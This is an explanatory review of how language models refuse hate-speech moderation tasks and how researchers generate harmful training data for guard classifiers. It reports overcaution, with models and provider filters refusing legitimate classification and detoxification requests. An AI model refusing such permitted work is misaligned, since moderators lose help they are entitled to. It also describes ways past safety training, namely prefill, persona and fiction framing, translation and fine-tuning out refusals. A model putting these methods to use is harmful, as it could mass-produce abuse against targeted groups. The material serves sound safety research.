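Im and colleagues also compared each target group's share of the false refusals with its share of the original posts. A ratio above 1 means models refused posts about that group disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. Swear words seemed to matter less than overall toxicity. In the dataset with the most refusals, only about 20% of the refused posts contained swear words.

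Translating the English posts into Chinese, detoxifying them in Chinese and translating the results back into English cut the false refusal rate from 11.78% to 1.09%. The end result was still a civil English version of each post, so the translation worked much like a jailbreak, except that the refusals it bypassed were mistaken.

### GPT-5's refusals to classify hate

A model can refuse even to classify content, though this seems even safer than rewriting it because the reply need only name a category. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to classify 1,178 posts that combined text with an image. GPT-5 refused 261 of them (22.16%), while each of the other eight models refused fewer than 1%.

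Each post had separate labels for its text, its image and the combination of the two, so readers can tell whether GPT-5 was reacting to the overall message or to parts that looked hateful. The shares below are approximate because the published counts by type leave out six posts.

| Text alone | Image alone | Combined message | Posts | Refused by GPT-5 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | 361 | 1 | 0.3 |
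| Hateful | Harmless | Harmless | 119 | 46 | 39 |
| Hateful | Hateful | Harmless | 66 | 44 | 67 |
| Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | 192 | 79 | 41 |

GPT-5 refused harmless posts with hateful-looking parts, such as satire, more often than posts that were hateful throughout. This would be expected if it responded to those parts without accounting for how they were used.

Sun and colleagues then set up a simulated courtroom. Another model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, argued for and against calling the post hateful, and GPT-5 acted as judge. GPT-5's refusal rate fell to 6.54%. They attribute the fall partly to presenting the task as judging content instead of generating it.

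That explanation is plausible but untested. The courtroom gave GPT-5 both sides of an argument as well as a new role, and the arguments may have supplied the context it needed. The original prompt had also asked for a classification by an AI safety expert, so it did not present the task as generating hate. A cleaner test would change GPT-5's role and leave out the debate.

Some refusals come from a provider's filter instead of the model. When Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to Opus 5, the filter stopped 794 and the model refused 790. Of the prompts the filter stopped, 517 came from sets labelled harmless. A moderator may therefore get no answer to a legitimate request even if the model would have answered it.

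### When an explanation is itself harmful

Asking for an explanation instead of the content changes what the model produces, but the explanation can be harmful too. An explanation of why a post is hateful gives a hostile reader little to use, but someone who understands exactly why a security system fails may need no further instructions to break into it.

OpenAI responded by training models to judge the content of their replies more than the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to choose between complying and refusing, answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the details even when the request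 was neutral and suggested safer ways to get help.

The method, called safe completion, uses reinforcement learning with two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining and a useful alternative. These invented scores show how the reward works:

| Reply to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
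| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Explanation with one mildly risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. OpenAI's threshold for illegal activities is "meaningful facilitation", so a reply is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to causing harm. For example, a broad overview of common car-theft methods is acceptable, but targeted or actionable help is not. Intent still matters in one case, when the user clearly states a wish to cause harm. The model should then refuse even general information that it would otherwise give.

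Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other reply more helpful in 30%. In automated grading, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activities, though Yuan and colleagues judged the additional failures to be less severe.

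The corresponding comparison between GPT-5 and o3 also favored safe completion, but those models differ in many other ways. Of the replies that failed the safety check on questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

A general answer may still be unsafe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. They sorted the replies to the ambiguous versions by the kind of help given, but refusals were too rare to analyze.

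| Reply to an ambiguous request | Judged unsafe (%) |
|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 58.14 |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 18.65 |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52.06 |

High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. The models chose how to reply and may have answered directly when a request looked less risky, so this difference does not show that leaving out details makes an answer more dangerous. Still, the table shows that a lack of step-by-step instructions is not a reliable sign of safety. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that high-level answers can still reveal mechanisms and weak points.

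They also found that models were less consistently safe across the three versions of a task when the task called for an explanation than when it called for a plan or procedure. The risk in a procedure is easy to see, but the dangerous part of an explanation may be a single detail about why something fails.

Replacing the task with a safer one had the best results. For the moderator, this could mean offering a civil version of a post instead of a second hateful one. The model deliberately changes what it produces, and the user can see the change.

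Small changes in wording also affected whether replies were safe. Uppaal and colleagues tried five wordings of each ambiguous request. On average, the replies were all safe for 53.24% of requests, all unsafe for 21.39%, and mixed for 25.37%. This instability is another reason Jordan's experiment should have included a paraphrase control.

Safe-completion training also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within limits it can identify. Uppaal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 what kind of response would be appropriate for ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely, and it often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

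The exact rates depend on an automated grader. In a check on one model's replies to ambiguous requests, the grader's harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the human raters differed from one another by 0.56. The prompts were also synthetic, and real users may word their requests differently.

### Why explanations can't replace examples in training data

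A moderation classifier has to label posts, and explanations of hate are a different kind of text. So if models will explain hate but not write it, their explanations alone may not be enough to train the classifier.

*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) defines a good explanation as one that states whether the post is hateful, quotes the words that matter, identifies the targeted group, and is consistent. To check the quotation, Hu and Lee hide the quoted words and measure how much the model's estimated probability of hate changes. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the quotation scores 0.7. Quoting the entire post scores zero, because that doesn't show which words mattered.

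All of this depends on having a post to explain. Without the posts, the explanations would contain many careful statements about stereotypes and target groups, but few of the insults, jokes and coded phrases that a classifier has to recognize. Quoted fragments would help only a little, because the same words can be hateful in one post and part of a rebuttal in another.

Labelling the explanations wouldn't solve the problem. If the developer labels them hateful, the classifier may learn to flag people who discuss or oppose hate, repeating the use–mention error. Labelling them harmless would still leave the classifier without hateful examples. This is an inference from how the two kinds of text differ, since Hu and Lee evaluated explanations but did not train classifiers on them.

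Explanations can still supplement the posts by showing which words and target group make a post hateful, and a well-supported explanation that contradicts a post's label may reveal a labelling mistake. But the hateful posts must come from real users, human writers or a generator, and asking a generator for them is the fourth request in the moderator's table.

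## How do dataset builders obtain harmful examples from models that refuse?

Harmful text for training a moderation classifier is harder to find than harmless text, and the available examples cover some kinds of harm far better than others. Developers who want a safety-tuned model to write the missing examples must first get past its refusals, and their method affects what the dataset contains.

### Why harmful examples are scarce

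Hateful posts are a small share of what people write online, so annotators must read a lot of ordinary text to find them. *ToxiLab* (2024), a study of synthetic training data, puts the cost of labelling enough text in the millions. *Fence* (2026) calls the shortage of harmful examples a major challenge in training small guard models.

Some risks barely appear in public data. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, mention a public dataset with fewer than ten examples about child safety. They also doubt anyone could find a ready-made dataset to fit a company's own rules on how its chatbot should discuss competitors.

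Collections of real posts also concentrate on a few targets. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined HateXplain, a standard set of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. The three most common target groups account for 44.4% of its labelled examples, and the ten least common together account for 2.7%. The largest group has 894 times as many examples as the smallest. Another widely used Twitter dataset doesn't record the target, so nobody can check which groups it underrepresents.

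A developer who generates text can choose how many examples to request about each group. *Guardians and Offenders*, a 2025 survey, adds that generated text reduces the need for ethically sensitive posts by real people. OffensiveLang, an early dataset in the survey, contains 8,270 offensive and inoffensive texts that ChatGPT wrote about 38 groups.

### From a list of targets to a training set

In most projects, the developers choose targets, have one or more models generate text, remove the refusals, label what remains and balance the result. The PersonaHate project shows how much text each step discards.

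Zhang and colleagues chose 34 identity groups as targets. To vary the writing, they also collected personas, which are short descriptions of imagined speakers. They used GPT-4o to infer 305,616 personas from hateful posts on 4chan's political board and took another 200,000 from a general-purpose collection. After removing near-duplicates among the 4chan personas, they selected 2,285 personas from both sources, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. They paired every persona with every group twice, once to ask for favorable views and once for hostile ones. They sent the resulting 155,380 prompts to each of eight models.

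| Stage | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Prompts sent to the eight models | 1,243,040 |
| Replies left after removing refusals | 791,283 |
| Replies labelled hateful | 109,788 |
| Balanced training set, half of it hateful | 67,452 |

Only 13.9% of the remaining replies were hateful, partly because half the prompts had asked for favorable views. Four general language models and two moderation tools labeled the replies, and a reply counted as hateful if at least four of the six flagged it. On HateXplain posts, this rule caught 91.8% of the hateful ones, and 74.2% of its flags were correct. On 400 of the generated texts, it matched the majority label of three human annotators 87.0% of the time. All four language models had also generated part of the dataset, so they were partly labeling their own output.

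For the training set, the researchers took up to 1,000 hateful texts per group and an equal number of harmless ones. Only two groups had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts: heterosexual people (854) and atheists (872). Generating the whole corpus required about $120 in fees and 40 hours of GPU time.

Text that remains after refusals are removed may still be harmless. Baracaldo and colleagues generate risky questions, remove near-duplicates, and keep only the questions that a guard model rates as unsafe under the organization's own policy. They also generate a safe reply to each question and check that. The check on the questions matters because open models had trouble writing harmful ones for some risks, and an earlier version of the pipeline let the harmless results through without warning. Putting more sample questions in the prompt helped. Even when a generator complies with a request for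 "unsafe" examples, its output reflects what it was trained to treat as unsafe, which may differ from the policy the classifier has to enforce.

### Starting the reply or changing the model

PersonaHate frames its requests as fiction. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) used prefill to produce 100,000 harmful requests for training a small guard model. It generated them with Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a safety-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, and included sample requests from an existing dataset in each prompt.

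In a test of 10,000 attempts, the model produced a request 13.02% of the time when the researchers only asked for one, and 96.81% of the time when they also supplied the start of its reply, a technique called prefill. At those rates, collecting 100,000 requests would take about 768,000 attempts without prefill and 103,000 with it. Telling the model to begin its reply agreeably, without supplying the words, worked only 10.42% of the time. Prefill works so well because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The researchers counted any output without a refusal phrase as a success, so some of the 96.81% may have been harmless.

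Lee and colleagues then used two models to generate replies to these requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote refusals, and a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples wrote harmful answers. They also included requests with no reply, so that the classifier would also learn to judge a request alone. Llama Guard 3, a much larger guard model, labelled all three kinds of example.

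In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset about finance, medicine and law, aiming for requests whose harm is visible only to someone who knows the jargon. They used automatic filters and a vote among three people to reduce more than 765,000 Wikipedia page titles to 2,646 technical terms, then had GPT-4o write harmful requests around each one. To avoid refusals, they borrowed the opening from HarmAug, but they describe adding it to their instructions rather than to the model's reply. They call this step essential, although a similar instruction had not helped with Gemma, so a method that fails on one model may work on another.

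Choi and colleagues generated the harmful replies with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a model from 2023, because early models comply more readily. A small, old model's answers are probably less useful to a criminal than a current model's, but they may also be less like the text that a guard model has to catch today.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the text | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmAug | 100,000 harmful requests, each with a refusal, a harmful reply and a blank | Gemma 1.1 (requests), Llama 3 (refusals), fine-tuned Llama 2 (harmful replies) | Llama Guard 3 |
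| ExpGuard | 58,928 prompts and prompt–reply pairs | GPT-4o (specialist prompts), Mistral 7B (compliant replies), Gemma 3 (refusals), existing human data | Agreement of at least two of three models on the exact category |
| PersonaHate | 791,283 texts, with 67,452 in the training set | Eight models | Agreement of at least four of six judges |

Experts also checked ExpGuard's test questions about finance. Their agreement with the models was very high (0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they were reviewing labels the models had already assigned, which makes agreement more likely. No experts checked the medical and legal questions.

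Some researchers avoid refusals by choosing a model with few restrictions. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used "uncensored" models to rewrite 200 harmful 4chan posts, and OpenAI's moderation tool still rated 184 of the results as harmful. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) had each of 74 open models write risky examples paired with similar-looking harmless ones, so any one model's refusals mattered less. However, many licences forbid using a model's output to train other models, as Baracaldo and colleagues point out, which limits the choice of models.

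### Fine-tuning a generator

A developer can also train the refusals out of an open model. *ToxiLab* compares this with ordinary prompting. When the researchers prompted six families of open models for hate speech, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B produced valid examples at least 85% of the time. Two Llama models managed at most 10%, and Gemma refused. The same Llama models produced valid political content at least 65% and 85% of the time, so their low yield on hate speech was due to the subject, not a general inability to write examples.

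The researchers then fine-tuned a Mistral model on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts and had it generate new ones. To compare the methods, they trained a small classifier on each set of generated text and measured its F1 score.

| Kind of content | Prompting only | Fine-tuned on this kind alone (best run) | Fine-tuned on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.672 |
| Sexual content | 0.534 | 0.755 | 0.835 |
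| Violence | 0.700 | not reported | 0.713 |
| Self-harm | 0.560 | not reported | 0.541 |

Fine-tuning on hate speech alone gave slightly worse results than prompting, despite the paper's general conclusion that fine-tuned models did better. Fine-tuning on a mixture of hate, violence and sexual content improved the results for all three categories. The score for self-harm, which the mixture did not include, fell a little, but it rose to 0.788 when the researchers added harmful examples written by a GPT model.

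This kind of fine-tuning requires some existing harmful examples, but not always thousands. For the Llama 2 model that wrote HarmAug's harmful replies, 100 were enough. Fine-tuning can also make the output worse. The fine-tuned models sometimes repeated a sentence several times or produced strings of random characters, and one output was a polite refusal to insult anyone. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) uses no human labels and trains a model to follow written principles that define harmful behavior, but the model may learn to score well by writing incoherent text.

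People can also write the examples, and in some projects they still supply much of the data. Existing human-written datasets account for 27,887 of ExpGuard's 56,653 training samples, and another 8,859 come from real conversations with chatbots. But in WildGuardMix, the dataset from which HarmAug took its sample requests, annotators wrote only 2% of the samples and 87% are synthetic. Human writing remains valuable because generated text only partly captures how people write on real platforms. When Zhang and colleagues mixed generated texts from PersonaHate with real posts, annotators judged 59.0% of the generated texts and 77.5% of the real posts to be human-written.

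### What refusals remove from the data

Framing reduces refusals more in some models than in others. Zhang and colleagues compared direct requests with their persona prompts on three commercial models, giving each model 3,400 prompts per method. The last two columns are calculated from the refusal rates.

| Generator | Refused, direct request (%) | Refused, persona prompt (%) | Replies left from 3,400 persona prompts | Share of the remaining text (%) |
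|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2 | 29.5 | 2,397 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 79.9 | 683 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100.0 | 87.7 | 418 | 11.9 |

All three models received the same number of prompts, but GPT-4o-mini produced about 69% of the remaining text. Direct requests would have yielded about 129 replies, all from GPT-4o-mini. The personas therefore make the dataset larger and more varied, but GPT-4o-mini's vocabulary and style still dominate it.

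These refusal rates come from a keyword search, which misses unusually worded refusals. A second filter looked for replies that discuss hate in the abstract or comment on the task. It flagged another 8.6% of outputs across all eight models as implicit refusals, including 14.0% of Claude's. The paper gives the same total of 791,283 texts before and after this filter, so it is unclear whether those replies are still in the dataset.

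The drop in refusals may also overstate the effect of personas. The fictional frame was introduced together with the persona, and either could have caused the drop. The three refusal rates for persona prompts also match those of the full run to the decimal, so they probably come from that run, in which half the prompts asked for favorable views. If the direct requests asked only for hateful text, some of the drop reflects milder requests.

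A reply that passes the filter is often not hateful. In the full run, the judges labelled 3.6 to 4.3% of the commercial models' replies as hateful, compared with 15.1 to 18.7% for the five open models. The commercial models wrote about 20% of the text but only about 5% of the hateful text. At those rates, the 10,200 persona prompts in the table would yield about 131 hateful replies: 86 from GPT-4o-mini, 27 from Gemini and 18 from Claude. The low rates could mean that the commercial models answered the favorable prompts and refused the hostile ones, or that they toned down their hostile answers.

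Adding open models solves the shortage of harmful examples but creates an imbalance. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.2% of its prompts and wrote about 26% of all the hateful text. Models that refuse more often can still add variety. Claude wrote only 2.4% of the texts, but when Zhang and colleagues mapped the dataset by meaning, Claude's texts were closest to 5.8% of the map.

Refusal rates also vary with the group a request attacks. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 harmful requests, changed only the target group, using 41 groups, and tested the requests on GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were one of the targets with the most refusals, and Americans, Canadians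 and the French had the fewest. Most models also refused requests attacking transgender people more often than those attacking men, though GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

When a model refuses more requests about groups that are frequent targets of real hate, the dataset ends up with fewer examples about those groups. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests about one group and 60% of requests about another. If the developer sends a thousand requests about each, the dataset will have 100 texts about the first group and 400 about the second.

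PersonaHate shows a weaker version of this effect. Each group appeared in 36,560 prompts. Prompts about Jews produced 20,461 usable replies (56%), and prompts about men produced 25,961 (71%). But the dataset has more hateful examples about Jews (5,515) than about men (1,166), so the number of usable replies about a group is a poor guide to the number of hateful ones. This may be partly because the personas come from 4chan users who were already writing hateful posts. The judges may also recognize antisemitism more easily than hostility to men.

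Balancing the groups afterwards can't restore the kinds of hate that a model refused to write. If a model will express polite contempt but won't write threats, a group can have its full 1,000 examples without a single threat. Subtle abuse can also be missing. *ToxiLab* reports that prompted open models tended to write blunt abuse and had trouble with anything more nuanced.

Labelling rules can remove material too. ExpGuard drops a sample if its three judges choose three different categories, even when all three consider it harmful. This makes the labels more reliable but discards examples that combine several kinds of harm. The rule removed 4.8% of the generated specialist samples.

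### Releasing the text and the method

The argument for generating harmful text is that moderation tools work badly where they lack examples. In one benchmark, for instance, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 89.6% on hate about religion but 78.3% on hate about sexuality. Generating the text can also reduce how much abuse people have to read. In PersonaHate, six model judges made about 4.7 million judgments, while human annotators read 400 samples in each of three quality checks.

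The same examples can also teach a model to write abuse, as *NodeSyn* (2026) acknowledges of its own synthetic test data. Releasing a working method carries a different risk, because people can use it to produce new text about any target, whereas a dataset has a fixed size and soon becomes dated. A fine-tuned generator is riskier still, because it needs no special prompt.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their project did not create the ability to generate hate speech, because the models they used were already public. They concede that combining the steps into a scalable pipeline may add to the risk of misuse. This concession matters because the pipeline's main advantage is making large amounts of varied hate speech easy to produce.

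The projects differ in how much access they give. Lee and colleagues released their code, guard model and synthetic data openly, and their ethics statement discusses safety benefits, cost and energy use but not misuse. Choi and colleagues warn about misuse and plan to put the sensitive parts of their data in a repository that requires users to accept terms. PersonaHate's release includes the code, the selected personas and a sample of the training set. Zhang and colleagues promise to set terms of responsible use, edit prompts where necessary and release no public tool for generating hate. *ToxiLab* restricts access to its fine-tuned models.

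Terms of use may deter casual misuse of a dataset, but they do little to prevent misuse of a method that the accompanying paper explains. They also don't protect the people who had to read the harmful material while building the dataset. Choi and colleagues used co-authors who work in finance as expert annotators. These volunteers were briefed on the harmful content beforehand, encouraged to take breaks, and allowed to stop at any time.

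PersonaHate used 4chan posts only to infer personas and kept the posts themselves out of the training data. Annotators compared the personas with their source posts, rated their accuracy 4.2 out of 5 on average, and flagged 3.2% as stereotypes. But an accurate persona is also a profile of a real, if anonymous, person who wrote the post for another purpose.

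## Does training on this text make moderation classifiers better?

Training on generated text sometimes improves moderation classifiers. It has helped most when the classifier had little relevant training, or when the test posts differed from those it was trained on. A classifier that already has many human-written examples of the kind of posts it will classify gains little and may get worse.

### Gains and losses side by side

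Lee and colleagues, who built HarmAug, trained the same 435-million-parameter classifier twice, once on WildGuardMix alone and once with their generated text added. Adding the text raised the average F1 on four public benchmarks from 72.7 to 73.6 out of 100.

It raised another measure, AUPRC, from 79.6 to 83.6. A classifier gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold usually catches more harmful texts but causes more false alarms, so precision and recall depend on the threshold. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold, while F1 describes a single threshold.

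HarmAug's text improved the ranking of requests more than the decisions at one threshold, so a moderation team would have to choose its threshold well to get the full benefit. For example, suppose two classifiers both give two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.4. The first gives three harmless requests 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, each catches one harmful request with no false alarms, so their F1 is the same. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both harmful requests, with one false alarm from the first classifier and none from the second. The second ranks the requests better, so it has the higher AUPRC.

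The gain was also uneven. AUPRC rose by 9.2 and 7.2 points on the two benchmarks that contain only prompts, but fell slightly on the test portion of WildGuardMix, which most resembles the original training data. F1 fell from 83.8 to 83.3 on HarmBench. Swapping in synonyms and randomly inserting, moving or deleting words in the existing examples, which needs no language model, raised average AUPRC to 81.6. This was half of the full gain, though F1 fell to 71.3.

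Other researchers have made similar comparisons. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on PersonaHate, and Choi and colleagues trained their guard model, ExpGuard, with and without its specialist text. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) used small purpose-built generators instead of a chat model. *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets* (Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 Curie, an older OpenAI model, to imitate six existing datasets. *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024) had three open models paraphrase real posts. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) trained models to rewrite toxic posts politely, which requires the same kind of toxic text as classification.

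| Study | Role of the generated text | Test data | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Added to WildGuardMix | Four public benchmarks | 72.7 | 73.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sole fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B | Three human-written sets, one model-written | 70.7 | 78.4 |
| Choi and colleagues | Added to general safety data | Their own specialist prompts | 85.3 | 93.3 |
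| Choi and colleagues | Added to general safety data | Prompts from public benchmarks | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Stood in for half of the real text | Four human-written sets | 44.0 | 46.7 |
| Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz | Added to real text | Hateful tweets | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz | Added to real text | Condescending language | 71.8 | 73.7 |
| Casula and colleagues | Replaced all real text | Posts from the same dataset | 81.1 | 75.4 |
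| Casula and colleagues | Replaced all real text | Tweets from another dataset | 50.7 | 68.7 |
| Pletenev and colleagues | Replaced all human toxic text | Human-written toxic posts | 48.1 | 32.2–45.9 |

The scores are versions of F1, except those of Pletenev and colleagues, which combine politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Only the two scores within a row are comparable. The Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz rows compare the best classifier of each kind, and the Casula rows use paraphrases from Mixtral, the largest of the three models.

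### Weak baselines and familiar tests

PersonaHate's 7.7-point gain is measured against a general chat model that was only instructed to classify the text. Fine-tuning teaches such a model both how to do the task and what hate looks like. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 9.1 to 67.4, mainly because it had started so badly. On one benchmark it scored 24.6 before fine-tuning, while flagging every text would have scored 63. The main comparisons don't include a Llama model fine-tuned on the same amount of human-written text, so they don't show how much of the gain is specific to PersonaHate.

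Detectors that had already trained on hate or toxicity data gained only 0.5 to 4.3 points. Those averages also mix two kinds of test. Three of the four benchmarks contain posts by people, and the fourth contains text by language models. Separating them changes the picture:

| Detector | Change on model-written text | Average change on human-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
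| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not previously fine-tuned | +7.5 | +7.7 |

On average, the two strongest detectors did not improve on human-written posts. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which had trained on 13 English hate speech datasets, fell from 90.8 to 84.6 on one set of tweets. Llama, which had no such training, improved about equally on both kinds of text.

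The model-written texts come from *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected 7,838 samples from six language models and labelled them by hand. The samples concern the same 34 identity groups as PersonaHate, so the test resembles the training data in subject as well as in being written by language models.

Doing well on such text is still useful, because people can use language models to post hate in bulk. Shen and colleagues tested eight detectors on their samples, and the best had an F1 of 86.4. Google's Perspective scored 87.8 on text from GPT-3.5 but 62.1 on text from GPT-4. False alarms were a large part of the problem. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless samples, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless text fell from 81.5% to 46.3%. A detector therefore needs harmless model-written examples as well as hateful ones. Training it on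 text from one generation of models may not make it accurate on text from the next.

ExpGuard's advantage also depends on the test. On Choi and colleagues' own test of financial, medical and legal content, it beat WildGuard by 8.9 points on prompts and 15.3 on replies. On public benchmarks, it was 1.5 points ahead on prompts and 0.3 behind on replies. The two models differ in much of their training data, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of one kind of data. Choi and colleagues tested this more directly by retraining ExpGuard with one kind left out at a time.

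| Training data | Specialist prompts | Specialist replies | Public prompts | Public replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 78.5 |
| Without generated specialist text | 85.3 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| Without real chatbot conversations | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.1 | 77.9 |
| Without human-written safety data | 93.4 | 92.3 | 81.3 | 73.9 |

Training on the generated specialist text raised ExpGuard's score by 8.0 points on specialist prompts and by less than one point everywhere else. ExpGuard scored 92.0 on specialist replies without that text, so its large lead over WildGuard there hardly depended on it. Human-written data improved scores on the public benchmarks the most.

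The case for generated text is stronger where human examples don't exist yet. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled texts about newer subjects of hate, such as vaccines, mask wearing and the war in Ukraine, and fine-tuned three models on them. On a separate benchmark covering those subjects, Cardiff-RoBERTa's score rose from 61.1 to 72.7 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 61.0 to 76.7. Cardiff-RoBERTa had gained almost nothing from the full PersonaHate training set, so how new the subject was seems to have mattered more than the amount of text.

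### Adding to real data and replacing it

Casula and colleagues had each of their three models paraphrase 30,132 training posts from Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset drawn from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. They then trained classifiers on the real posts, the paraphrases or both. The scores below are for Mixtral's paraphrases. HateCheck is a set of test cases designed to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors.

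| Training data | Same dataset | Tweets from another dataset | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 81.1 | 50.7 | 38.6 |
| Paraphrases | 75.4 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Both | 81.1 | 59.3 | 61.9 |

Replacing the real posts with paraphrases made the classifier worse on posts like the originals but much better on unfamiliar ones. Adding the paraphrases to the real posts kept the original performance and much of the improvement on unfamiliar posts, so it is the safer choice for a developer who has real data.

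ToxiGAN's test replaced half of the real training text with generated text. The system uses a chat model, Llama 3.2, only to write neutral sentences. A separate small network for each kind of toxicity learns to write toxic text from real examples. Training alternates between making the toxic text less similar in meaning to the neutral sentences and making it harder for a second network to distinguish from real posts.

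A BERT classifier trained on half of the real data had an F1 of 44.0 on the toxic categories. Replacing the missing half with ToxiGAN's text raised this to 46.7, about the same as using all the real data (46.4). But using all the real data added only 2.4 points, so even a method that didn't help would have scored close to it. Translating real posts into German and back did nearly as well as ToxiGAN, at 45.6. Text from a small version of GPT-4.1, prompted directly, lowered the score to 42.7. Li and colleagues suspect that the chat model's safety training made its text too bland, in which case the classifier was learning from nearly neutral sentences labeled toxic.

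Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz also blame a safety mechanism for their results. They fine-tuned one copy of Curie on the toxic texts in each dataset and another on the rest, then generated about 40,000 texts with each. They kept only the texts that a classifier trained on the original data confidently assigned to the intended category. For one set of tweets, only 1,521 of 42,540 supposedly toxic texts passed this filter.

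On all four English hate datasets and a German dataset of toxic comments, the best classifier trained on real text alone beat every classifier that also used generated text. The exception was patronizing and condescending language, such as that about people in need. There, using generated text to balance the two categories raised the best score by 1.9 points. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suggest that Curie's safety filter restricted hate but let condescension through.

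The number of usable texts doesn't fit that explanation well. More than half of the toxic texts passed the filter for two of the hate datasets, compared with 23% for condescension, yet only the condescension classifier improved. That gain is tentative because Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz did not test it for significance.

Replacing the real text entirely with generated text was riskier. In 12 comparisons across the six datasets, classifiers trained this way were significantly worse in four and significantly better in none. In the worst case, the score on a set of tweets fell from 92.4 to 45.7.

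### What paraphrases lose

Casula and colleagues had two expert annotators read 3,000 of the paraphrases, half of them based on hateful posts. Almost half of the 3,000 no longer matched their original label, mostly because a hateful post had become harmless. More than a third no longer mentioned the group the original was about. References to gender, race and sexuality disappeared especially often, and when a post was about several identities, more than half of the paraphrases kept only one or none.

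The words most typical of hateful posts also changed. They were mainly slurs and profanity in the real posts, but the paraphrases had no slurs in the top ten for any group, and ordinary words such as "individuals" and "woman" had replaced them. A classifier trained on the paraphrases may learn to treat a mere mention of women as a sign of hate.

Casula and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases improved some scores by adding vocabulary and making the classifier less dependent on particular slurs. The mismatched labels may also have helped. Many mild sentences kept the label "hateful", which would make a classifier quicker to flag posts. That could help on the second dataset, which counts offensive posts, a broader category than hate. If so, the higher score there partly reflects a looser definition, and the classifier would raise more false alarms under a strict hate policy.

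Filtering out the mismatched paraphrases also removed the benefit. When Casula and colleagues kept a paraphrase only if a classifier trained on the real posts assigned it to the original category, the hateful share of Mixtral's set fell from 26% to 3%. The score on the original dataset recovered to 80.2, but the scores on the other two fell back to about their level with real posts. A filter trained on existing data tends to keep text that resembles that data, which defeats the purpose of generating new text.

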